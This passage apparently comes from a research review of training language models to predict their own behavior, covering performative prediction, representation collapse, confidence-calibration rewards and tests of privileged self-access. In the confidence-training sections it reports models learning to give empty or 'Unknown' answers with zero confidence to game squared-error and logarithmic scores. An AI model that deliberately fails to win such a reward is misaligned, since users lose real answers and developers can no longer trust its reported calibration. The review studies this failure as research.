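Later work has loosened the conditions without removing this problem. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, but it still converges to a stable point rather than returning to the original behavior. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as a function of the model's predictions instead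 of its weights. This suits networks better, but a loss on self-predictions doesn't determine behavior, because many combinations of s and b in the example give the same prediction with different refusal rates. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives ε < γ/β as the convergence condition for ordinary retraining, with no guarantee if an assumption fails.

### Selection can restore the incentive

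Choosing among checkpoints by their scores can reward predictability even if no gradient step does. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a second problem, where an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect against an opponent that copied the agent's previous choice. Defecting earned the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and without an outer loop it did. With population-based training as the outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, and did so more with larger populations and more frequent selection.

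Agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop's rewarding of results over a longer period does not fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so selection favors its current policy because of benefits that came from its earlier choice. They found the same effect without an outer loop when they used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

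Self-prediction has this correlation built in, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the behavior. If a checkpoint has become more predictable for any reason, including a leak through shared weights, its predictions will tend to score better. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings has the same weakness if it compares total scores, because it will then select learning algorithms that get around the stop-gradient.

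Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment and change places at every step, so any benefit from what a learner does to its environment goes to the next learner placed there. In both test problems, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without selection. Some small populations were exceptions. With ten agents and selection after every step, for example, cooperation still reached 20%.

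Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where a news recommender learned to predict users' clicks. Its recommendations changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak predictors couldn't exploit their influence on users.

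Applying context swapping to self-prediction would test each checkpoint on another checkpoint's behavior, which no longer measures self-knowledge. Using a single frozen record of behavior avoids rewarding predictability, but it penalizes a checkpoint for correctly describing behavior that has changed since the record was made. For yes-or-no behavior, the two-sample score (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is a better basis for selection because it doesn't reward predictability as such. It still favors models that are easy to describe accurately, such as those that follow a crude rule.

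### A network that predicts its own features

Researchers haven't proved whether a self-predicting language model collapses into uniform behavior. The closest results concern self-predictive representation learning. In this method, a network's encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its predictor uses the features of one input, such as a video frame, to predict those of a related input, such as the next frame. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. An encoder that gives every input the same features makes this loss zero but is useless. Researchers call this collapse.

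*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) studied a linear version and proved, under a technical condition, that training drives the encoder's weights to zero if the gradient also flows through the features that serve as the target. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) later proved the same result without the extra assumptions. Letting the gradient flow through the target is the counterpart of joint training. A stop-gradient on the target can prevent the collapse, but Tian and colleagues showed that it fails without a separate predictor.

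*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the constant solution still has the lowest possible loss when a stop-gradient is used. Yao, Li and Liu explain in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) that a stop-gradient changes only the direction in which training moves, not the loss. Ponce and colleagues prove that, in general, the resulting updates don't descend any smooth function. Any protection against the constant solution therefore has to come from the path that training takes.

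Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identify conditions under which the path avoids collapse. They consider linear features, in a matrix Φ, and a linear predictor P. If

1. the predictor is always the best possible one for the current features,
2. no gradient flows through the target, and
3. training proceeds in infinitely small steps,

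then ΦᵀΦ stays constant. This matrix records the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, so vectors that start out different can't merge.

For the proof, let e be the prediction error for an input x, and let A be the average of x eᵀ. When no gradient flows through the target, the gradient with respect to Φ is 2APᵀ. The gradient with respect to P is 2ΦᵀA, which is zero because the predictor is already optimal. Multiplying the feature update by Φᵀ therefore gives zero, so the update is at right angles to the existing features and rotates them without shrinking them.

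Tang and colleagues tested these conditions in 100 simulations with two feature vectors that started at right angles. The vectors began to line up when the researchers let the gradient through the target, and also when they kept the stop-gradient but added noise to the optimal predictor. With steps of ordinary size, the vectors partially collapsed even when the other conditions held. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced a widely used method for images, similarly reports that features usually collapsed or performed poorly without a slowly changing copy of the encoder to supply the targets, unless the predictor learned faster than the layer beneath it.

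That slowly changing copy is a compromise between a frozen snapshot and constantly refreshed labels. Ponce and colleagues compared it with a plain stop-gradient in 10,000 random simulations with one-dimensional inputs. Training avoided the zero solution in 92.8% of trials with the slow copy and 82.0% with the stop-gradient alone.

Yao and colleagues propose an explanation for collapse. In their model, which matches data to learnable labels, nothing collapses if every item fits its label. If a small share of items can't fit, accuracy first rises quickly, and then the labels slowly merge. They saw this in a network trained on handwritten digits. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy eventually fell while the loss kept improving, whereas with one, accuracy stayed high for all 200 passes through the data. The items that can't fit resemble requests that a model refuses only some of the time. Both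 leave some error that no prediction can remove, but making the outputs more uniform reduces it. Since accuracy rises before it falls, a developer who checks for collapse only early in training could miss it.

Adding a preference for simplicity would make the problem worse. *SJEPA* (2026) rewards a network for finding simple laws that govern its own features, and proves that, without further constraints, the network can get the best score by erasing all variation in those features. Rewarding a model for short, simple self-descriptions would create a similar incentive if its behavior could change in response.

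Tang and colleagues need the predictor to be optimal at all times, and this is where the analogy with language models is weakest. Models start out poor at predicting themselves, so the condition fails from the first step. The example with three weights suggests that approximately meeting the condition still helps. If b learns ten times as fast as s, training on current behavior with a stop-gradient ends at a refusal rate of 0.610 instead of 0.692. Training the prediction's own weights first, or faster, should reduce drift, but this is an inference from a toy model.

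Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only collapse, so the features can still change. They rotate while keeping their variety, and in representation learning this change is the purpose of the training. Likewise, a language model could start refusing a different set of requests while its behavior stays as varied as before.

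## Experiments in which behavior was free to change

The examples so far had at most three weights, and most of the theorems apply to linear networks. Premakumar and colleagues used ordinary classifiers to test whether a network that learns to predict itself also changes what it is predicting.

### Networks that predict their own activations

In these experiments, a network's final layer had two jobs. It classified the input, and it predicted the activations of chosen hidden layers, meaning the numbers that those layers had just computed for the same input. With a for the activations and â for the prediction, the loss was

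L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²,

where L_c is the usual classification loss and n is the number of predicted activations. The auxiliary weight w_s sets how much self-prediction counts. Both â and a depend on the trained weights, and nothing blocked the gradient through either. Training could therefore lower the loss by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

Premakumar and colleagues used three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), recognizing objects in small photos (CIFAR-10), and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB). For MNIST, they tried hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons with auxiliary weights of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and trained each combination ten times. The larger CIFAR-10 network needed weights of only 0.5 to 2, while they used 100 or 500 for the IMDB network. Before comparing these networks with ordinary ones,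 they removed the self-prediction outputs so that both had the same structure.

They measured complexity in two ways. The simpler measure is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. If many of these weights are close to zero, some of the network's inputs have almost no effect on its output, so a narrow spread suggests a simpler network.

The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), describes how precisely the weights have to be set. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, and λ is the RLCT. If each of d weights matters separately, λ is d/2. It is lower if the weights can change in many ways without affecting the outputs. Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by taking small random steps around the trained weights. They chose the sampling settings by looking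 at loss curves, and one check on the sampling gave poor values, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The RLCT fell further as the auxiliary weight rose. The spread also fell further on IMDB and in most MNIST networks, but not consistently on CIFAR-10.

The exceptions were the MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden neurons and auxiliary weights of 20 or 50. Their average accuracy on the digits was low, presumably because self-prediction interfered with the main task, and their RLCT estimates were meaningless because training hadn't reached a minimum. In the other networks, accuracy barely changed, apart from a slight improvement on IMDB. So in most cases self-prediction changed the hidden activations but had little effect on behavior, at least as measured by accuracy.

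### Would a stop-gradient have prevented it?

A commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' post about this work, suggested that the network might always predict zero while training shrinks the activations until that prediction is nearly right. Training would then indirectly penalize large activations, with no self-modeling involved. The researchers replied that their loss also depends on how the activations vary together. They agreed that comparing their method with a plain activation penalty was a good idea, but they hadn't done so.

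It is also unclear why the activations changed at all. In the MNIST networks, the final layer takes as input the activations it has to predict, so it could copy them. The post reports that the layer moves toward copying them but does not copy them fully.

In a simple example, a model predicts a single activation a as wa, where w = 0 means always predicting zero and w = 1 means copying. The squared error is (1 − w)²a², and its gradient in a is 2(1 − w)²a, so training shrinks the activation unless the copy is perfect. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient in a becomes −2w(1 − w)a, because a still affects the prediction. At w = 0.5 the two gradients are 0.5a and −0.5a, so in this case the stop-gradient makes training enlarge the activation instead of shrinking it. Leaving the activation unchanged would also require blocking the gradient through the prediction's input.

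Premakumar and colleagues didn't test a stop-gradient, so nobody knows whether their networks would still have become simpler with one. They didn't test language models either, and they write in their post that it isn't yet clear how far the method scales.

The nearest evidence from language models comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, to predict ordinary text while a small extra network learned to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token (a word or piece of a word). A stop-gradient kept this second task from changing the transformer through the target, the actual next hidden state, but the gradient could still reach the transformer through the current state. This made the hidden states more compact, which was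 the intended effect. Teoh and colleagues note that learning to predict text already protects against collapse, but the model performed better with the stop-gradient than without it.

Blocking the target still matters, as it did in Tang and colleagues' simulations. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) found that blocking kept the similarity between learned features several orders of magnitude lower than it was without blocking.

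*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) is the closest follow-up to the study by Premakumar and colleagues. It shares two authors with that study but isn't a replication. The researchers trained image classifiers to also predict their own attention, the pattern of weights that determines which parts of an image influence the result. Self-prediction made up only 5% of the training objective. A second network then had to tell real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and it did better when the patterns came from a self-predicting network. This supports the idea that self-prediction makes a network easier for others to predict. However, the researchers recorded raw attention scores from the ordinary networks but scores modified by additional layers from the self-predicting ones, so some of the difference may come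 from those layers rather than from learning to predict.

### When a confidence score rewards wrong answers

The same problem arises when language models learn to state their confidence in their own answers. This is a kind of self-prediction, because the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct, and an answer key then determines whether it is. If one reward trains both the answer and the confidence, the model can affect the outcome it is predicting by choosing a different answer.

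Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. Under a squared-error score, a model that reports confidence q = p has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This is the variance term from the refusal example with its sign reversed, and it is highest, at zero, when p is 0 or 1. A model often can't find the right answer, so an easy way to get a perfect score is to give a nonsense answer and report zero confidence.

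Adding one point for a correct answer changes the expected reward to

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p all the way from 0 to 1. The model now always does better by being right more often. But the size of the bonus matters, and so does the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.2 this is about −0.30, while certain failure earns 0.

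| Chance of being right | Squared error only | Correctness + squared error | Correctness + double squared error | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove when the combination is safe. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for reporting confidence q and being right, S(q, 0) the penalty for reporting q and being wrong, and λ the bonus for a correct answer. The expected reward at honest confidence never falls as p rises if and only if

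S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong after reporting confidence p, and the bonus must be at least that large. For squared error, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

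Developers can remove the incentive to fail by scaling down the logarithmic score and preventing the model from reporting very low confidence values. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) multiply the score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and find that the incentive then disappears for confidence values above 1/203.

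### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues tested the correctness-plus-squared-error reward on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, they trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They compared this model with a copy trained only for correctness. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

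The combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness-only training. In a second experiment with 15,000 math problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. When the HotpotQA experiment was repeated with two other models, accuracy was 61.3% instead of 61.7% for OLMo-2 and 61.8% instead of 62.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was lower with the combined reward in all four comparisons, though each difference is small enough to be chance. On unfamiliar datasets, accuracy was 2.3 points higher after the HotpotQA training and 1.6 points lower after the math training.

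When Damani and colleagues dropped the correctness bonus, the model did what the algebra predicts. They started from the model that had already learned to answer correctly, and continued its training with the squared-error score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, for a perfect calibration score. (Applying the same score only to the confidence and the reasoning about it kept accuracy at 62.0%.)

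The logarithmic score gave less consistent results. Damani and colleagues built a small task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with confidence 0. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model learned to give that answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under squared error. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of failing deliberately. The main test there seems to have used questions that came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, where the model had the least incentive to give up.

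Tan and colleagues later found deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are some of the accuracies, with paragraphs again missing from the HotpotQA questions:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
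| Correctness + squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness + double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two unsafe combinations reduced accuracy by a larger fraction on hard questions than on easy ones. Doubling the squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. This fits the theory, because an answer sure to be wrong, given with confidence 0, has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50% (double squared error) or about 65% (logarithmic score).

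These thresholds don't fully predict what a model will do. On the hard questions of another math dataset, BigMath, the logarithmic score lowered accuracy only from 32.3% to 27.5%. An average of 32% may include many questions that the model nearly always gets right, and failing on those would lower its reward. The path of training probably matters too. The expected logarithmic reward is lowest at an accuracy of p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Between 0.27 and 0.65, a slight increase in accuracy raises the expected reward, even though giving up completely would raise it more. In that range, training can lead the model to give up only if it sometimes does so on its own, whereas the prompt in the guessing task suggested giving up.

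### Safe rewards can still cost accuracy

Even if the best policy under a reward is accurate, training may not find it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with the reward of Damani and colleagues and found a larger drop in accuracy. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult competition, and from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test.

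Their explanation is that the gradients conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often correct. Training can then reduce the calibration error by making confident responses rarer, which also makes correct responses rarer. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, because the proof concerns the best possible policy and the conflict arises while the model is still being trained toward it.

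The loss on AIME was larger than the average loss across all the math tests. When the correctness-only model also had to state its confidence, it averaged 57.4% on five math benchmarks, while the model with the combined reward averaged 56.5%. The combined-reward model scored higher on the three easier benchmarks and lower on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. But it also scored lower on all three programming tests, and an ablation also suggests that combining the rewards reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues' own method, which gives the answer and the confidence separate credit, averaged 60.8% in math, but 57.3% when they merged the two.

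The formula p² suggests why hard problems might suffer most. Its slope is 2p, while a correctness-only reward has a constant slope of 1. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the combined reward instead of 0.10, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The combined reward always increases with the chance of success, but it gives the model less incentive to improve on problems it usually fails.

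One of Tan and colleagues' results fits this idea. They also tested a hybrid of the squared-error and logarithmic scores, which is safe by their theory but has an even flatter slope at low p. A model with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.09 under the hybrid, compared with 0.16 under the combined reward and 0.40 under correctness alone. Accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33.1% with the hybrid, compared with 53.1% with correctness alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that accuracy under the safe rewards was largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, which is true of most of their results but not this one.

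Sometimes developers want training to change how a model responds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. The developers kept only questions on which the model's 16 sampled responses didn't all earn the same reward, since a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong can't teach it when to abstain. Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before this training and 12% afterward. The report notes that too little abstention produces confident errors and too much makes the model unhelpful. Damani and colleagues add that a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and so stop improving. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead applies the reward only to the model's confidence in an answer it has already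 given.

### From confidence to other behavior

In confidence training, unlike most self-prediction, an answer key determines which behavior is better. The correctness bonus uses that key to favor always being right over always being wrong, which would otherwise score the same. If a model predicts its own refusals, developers can add a similar bonus wherever they know whether it should refuse. Pres and colleagues used such a reward against blanket refusal, and they also ran Self-CTRL with both the rule and the response free to change. But often either response is acceptable, such as two good ways to phrase an answer. A correctness bonus then can't favor one over the other, and a joint prediction score will reward whichever habit is easier to predict.

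The effect of such a score on behavior varies widely, even for one model and one reward. When trained with a reward for correctness plus the logarithmic score, Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model lost all its accuracy on DeepMath and about 90% of it on hard HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, but only one percentage point on HotpotQA with every paragraph in place. These experiments show that joint training can change behavior, but a developer can't use them to predict how much it will change a particular language model. To find out, the developer has to compare the trained model with a copy saved before the training, or with a second model trained the same way but without the self-prediction reward.

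## Experiments with labels from a frozen snapshot

The labels can also come from a copy of the model saved before training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on hypothetical questions, using the recorded responses of such a snapshot as labels. Much of the later work repeats or disputes their results.

### From recorded responses to training questions

Each label is a simple property of one recorded response. For example, if the snapshot continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", a training question might ask for the second character of the model's response to that prompt, and the correct answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

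Binder and colleagues recorded responses at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. The model had to make its predictions without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise it could have written the whole response and read off the second character.

The training data contained about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts, including Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and questions about wealth. The test data came from six other sets, including sequences of animals and exam questions. Training and testing used questions about the same properties, so the tests measure transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of question. The experiments left out prompts that a model refused to answer, so the results don't show whether the method works for predicting refusals.

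On the new prompts, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Accuracy after training varied widely by task. GPT-4o correctly predicted the third word of its response less than 10% of the time, but it was right about 90% of the time on whether its answer would be among a given set of options.

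### A rival trained on the same records

A model could reach 49.4% without any special knowledge of itself. The training examples might show, for instance, which animals it tends to name, and any other model could learn that from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model predicts it, the first has privileged access, meaning that it uses something about itself that another model can't learn from those records.

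Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on records of Llama's behavior, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o's behavior. A difference in general ability can't explain both results, since each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

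More data didn't close the gap. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stayed at about 35% as the number of training examples grew from 10,000 to 30,000. The wording of the training questions also made little difference. They said "you" even though they were about another model. When they said "another model" instead, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

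Binder and colleagues also checked whether the predictions reflected how likely each response was. They sampled 20 responses at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the actual probabilities with the predicted ones. For the second character of an animal name, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, even though the training labels contained only the most likely response. The rival's error was 21.3 points. On ethical choices, however, Llama's error was 25.3 points after training, slightly higher than before, and the rival's was 19.5.

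### How far the behavior had moved

Training on the snapshot's records shifted the models' behavior, so those records no longer quite matched what the models had to predict. Binder and colleagues therefore recorded the trained model's new behavior, trained the rival on those records, and tested both models against them. This should slightly favor the rival, because it learned from the behavior it had to predict, while the self-trained model had learned from the older records.

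They call the shift small. Their appendix gives an indirect idea of its size, because it compares each model's predictions with the behavior of every other model, including the untrained versions:

| Predictor | Match with the target before its training | Match with the target after its training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, predicting GPT-4o | 40% | 50% |
| Llama 70B, predicting GPT-4o | 30% | 37% |
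| Llama 70B, predicting Llama 70B | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, predicting Llama 70B | 32% | 32% |

Llama's predictions match its old and new behavior equally often. For GPT-4o, the two rates differ by ten points. GPT-4's predictions match its old behavior 39% of the time and its new behavior 52% of the time.

GPT-4o's predictions may fit its new behavior better because they changed along with it, or because the new behavior is easier to predict. Guesses from other models, each trained only on records of its own behavior, don't show which explanation is right. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's guesses matched GPT-4o's behavior about four percentage points more often after GPT-4o's training than before, but a Llama model's guesses matched it two points less often.

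GPT-4o still beats Llama when both are scored against GPT-4o's original behavior, by 10 points compared with 13 for the new behavior. The comparison with the original behavior is a little unfair to Llama, which was trained on records of the new behavior. The shift in behavior therefore inflates GPT-4o's accuracy much more than its lead over Llama.

### Changing the behavior on purpose

To change the behavior deliberately, Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained ordinary prompts and responses but no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where the model's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

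No label described the new behavior, so the model can't have learned these predictions from a record of that behavior. The difference was greatest for ethical choices, where 76% of predictions matched the new behavior and 24% matched the old. It was smallest for the third character of the response, where 24.9% matched the new behavior and 18.3% matched the old. GPT-4 gave similar overall results, while Llama's were less consistent. When Llama was asked whether its answer would be among certain options, its predictions matched its old behavior about 70% of the time.

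This is weaker evidence than the comparison with a rival, because a rival might also have guessed how training on Claude's responses would change GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues didn't train a rival for this test, and argue only that another model is unlikely to shift in the same way. They also found that training on more of Claude's responses made the models lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this forgetting. A developer who trains self-prediction first and then continues with other training would need to check that the model can still predict itself.

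### What matching entropy rules out

To check that the models hadn't just become more predictable, Binder and colleagues dropped some test prompts so that the models' behavior had similar entropy before and after a change. Entropy measures how evenly responses are spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no property, it is one bit if each answer occurs half the time and zero if the answer is always the same.

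On the balanced prompts from the Claude experiment, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 36.3% of the time and its old behavior 21.3% of the time, almost the same as without balancing. This rules out the explanation that the model did better by guessing a few answers it had come to give more often.

But a model that has adopted a crude rule can also pass this check. For example, if it starts continuing number sequences by repeating the last number, it may still give even numbers half the time. The entropy then stays at one bit, even though every answer is now easy to predict.

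Comparison with a rival model covers this case better. As Binder and colleagues argue, a capable rival trained on the new behavior should learn such a rule too, so the rule wouldn't give the self-trained model much of a lead. But shared weights could still shift a model's behavior toward its own predictions in ways that are hard for a rival to learn. That would raise both the model's accuracy and its lead, which is why the ten-point lead on GPT-4o's original behavior matters.

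Both checks help explain where the accuracy came from, but they don't establish that the behavior stayed the same, because a model could pass both while answering many prompts differently from the snapshot.

### Where the advantage disappears

The trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting three properties of long responses: the main character's name in a story, the length of a response and whether a film review would be positive. Even in short responses, accuracy fell quickly after the first word. GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 61.6% of the time, its second 15.1% and its third 8.6%.

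Binder and colleagues hypothesize that the models simulate themselves, with earlier layers computing the response the model would give and later layers computing the property of that response. They didn't look for this mechanism inside the networks. It could work for one word, but a whole story requires hundreds of steps in which each word depends on the ones before it.

Llama learned to predict its own sycophancy, measured by whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, against a guessing baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama showed no privileged access to this behavior. Predictions of this kind are the more useful ones for an auditor.

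Training also didn't produce broader self-knowledge. On a test of how well models understand their own nature and situation, self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a control model trained on similar tasks that didn't require self-prediction. The self-trained model improved only at predicting its own next tokens, a task that closely resembles its training.

Blandfort and Pawar found the same limit in newer models. They trained four of them on 30,000 questions of the kind Binder and colleagues used, then measured accuracy on single prompts and the correlation between how often a model said it would do something and how often it did. The correlations are averages over several evaluations.

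| Model | Accuracy on single prompts | Correlation for general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models learned to predict individual responses without getting much better at describing how they usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar propose that when the network reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the upcoming response, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the prediction. A refusal rate over many situations isn't present in any single pass through the network, so fine-tuning can only teach it as a fact to memorize. They label this an interpretation and suggest experiments that could test it.

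Training directly on rates helped somewhat. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict how many out of 100 similar questions they would answer with "yes", using the models' measured rates as labels. On the test of demographic bias, all four models' self-reports improved more than an outside predictor did, with an extra gain in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. There was no consistent gain on sycophancy or on predicting which subjects a model would find difficult.

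### Later tests of privileged access

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the most favorable results since Binder and colleagues. The researchers kept the target model fixed and trained only a separate explainer, which started as a copy of the target or as another model. The explainers learned three tasks: describing the target's internal features, predicting the effect of changing its internal activations (activation patching), and predicting the effect of removing part of its input. On all three tasks, explainers that started as a copy of the target did better than those that started as other models, even more capable ones.

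Labels don't become outdated when the target is fixed, because its behavior can't drift. But the trained copy is no longer the model it describes, and developers would have to run both.

The same experiments suggest that privileged access is a matter of degree, since explainers that more closely resembled the target described its features better. This fits a result in Binder and colleagues' appendix, where GPT-4 matched GPT-4o's behavior 42% of the time after training on records of that behavior, compared with 37% for Llama. A copy may have an advantage mainly because it starts out computing things in nearly the same way as the target.

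Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning them. The tasks included predicting a word up to ten places into a response and identifying which of several similar questions had produced a given answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The other models had not been trained on records of the target model's behavior, so they may have done worse because they lacked information about it. Binder and colleagues' design rules out this explanation.

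One of their results is relevant to long responses. GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behavior, but the comparison doesn't establish that. If immediate answers are too one-sided, any instruction that makes a model hedge could bring it closer to the later choices, and an outside model might hedge just as well.

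In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test as Binder and colleagues on more realistic behavior and found no privileged access. They searched a model's responses to real users for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

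The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each on the other's data. The outside model did as well as the self-trained one at predicting either model's behavior. In the main experiments, self-trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversation but had no training on the target's behavior. The training worked and carried over to new types of prompts, but the evidence it taught the models to use seems to have been equally available to other models.

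These results are hard to reconcile completely. Predicting the effect of removing part of the input resembles the task of Karvonen and colleagues, yet the target's copy had an advantage in only one of the two studies. Model size may matter, since GPT-3.5 also had almost no advantage in the original experiments. How much an outsider can infer from the prompt may matter too, because privileged access helps little when any careful reader can see the cause.

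*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and judge whether they had written it at a high or low temperature. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models', according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. They relied on style. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. The test reveals little about whether a model can predict its own responses, because temperature acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, and the network can detect it only from the resulting text, which anyone can read.

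The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The strongest evidence still concerns short responses and fixed copies. Self-prediction can be useful without privileged access, since a trained model may report its behavior accurately even if another model could do the same. In that case, a developer could train the other model instead and leave the original model's weights unchanged.

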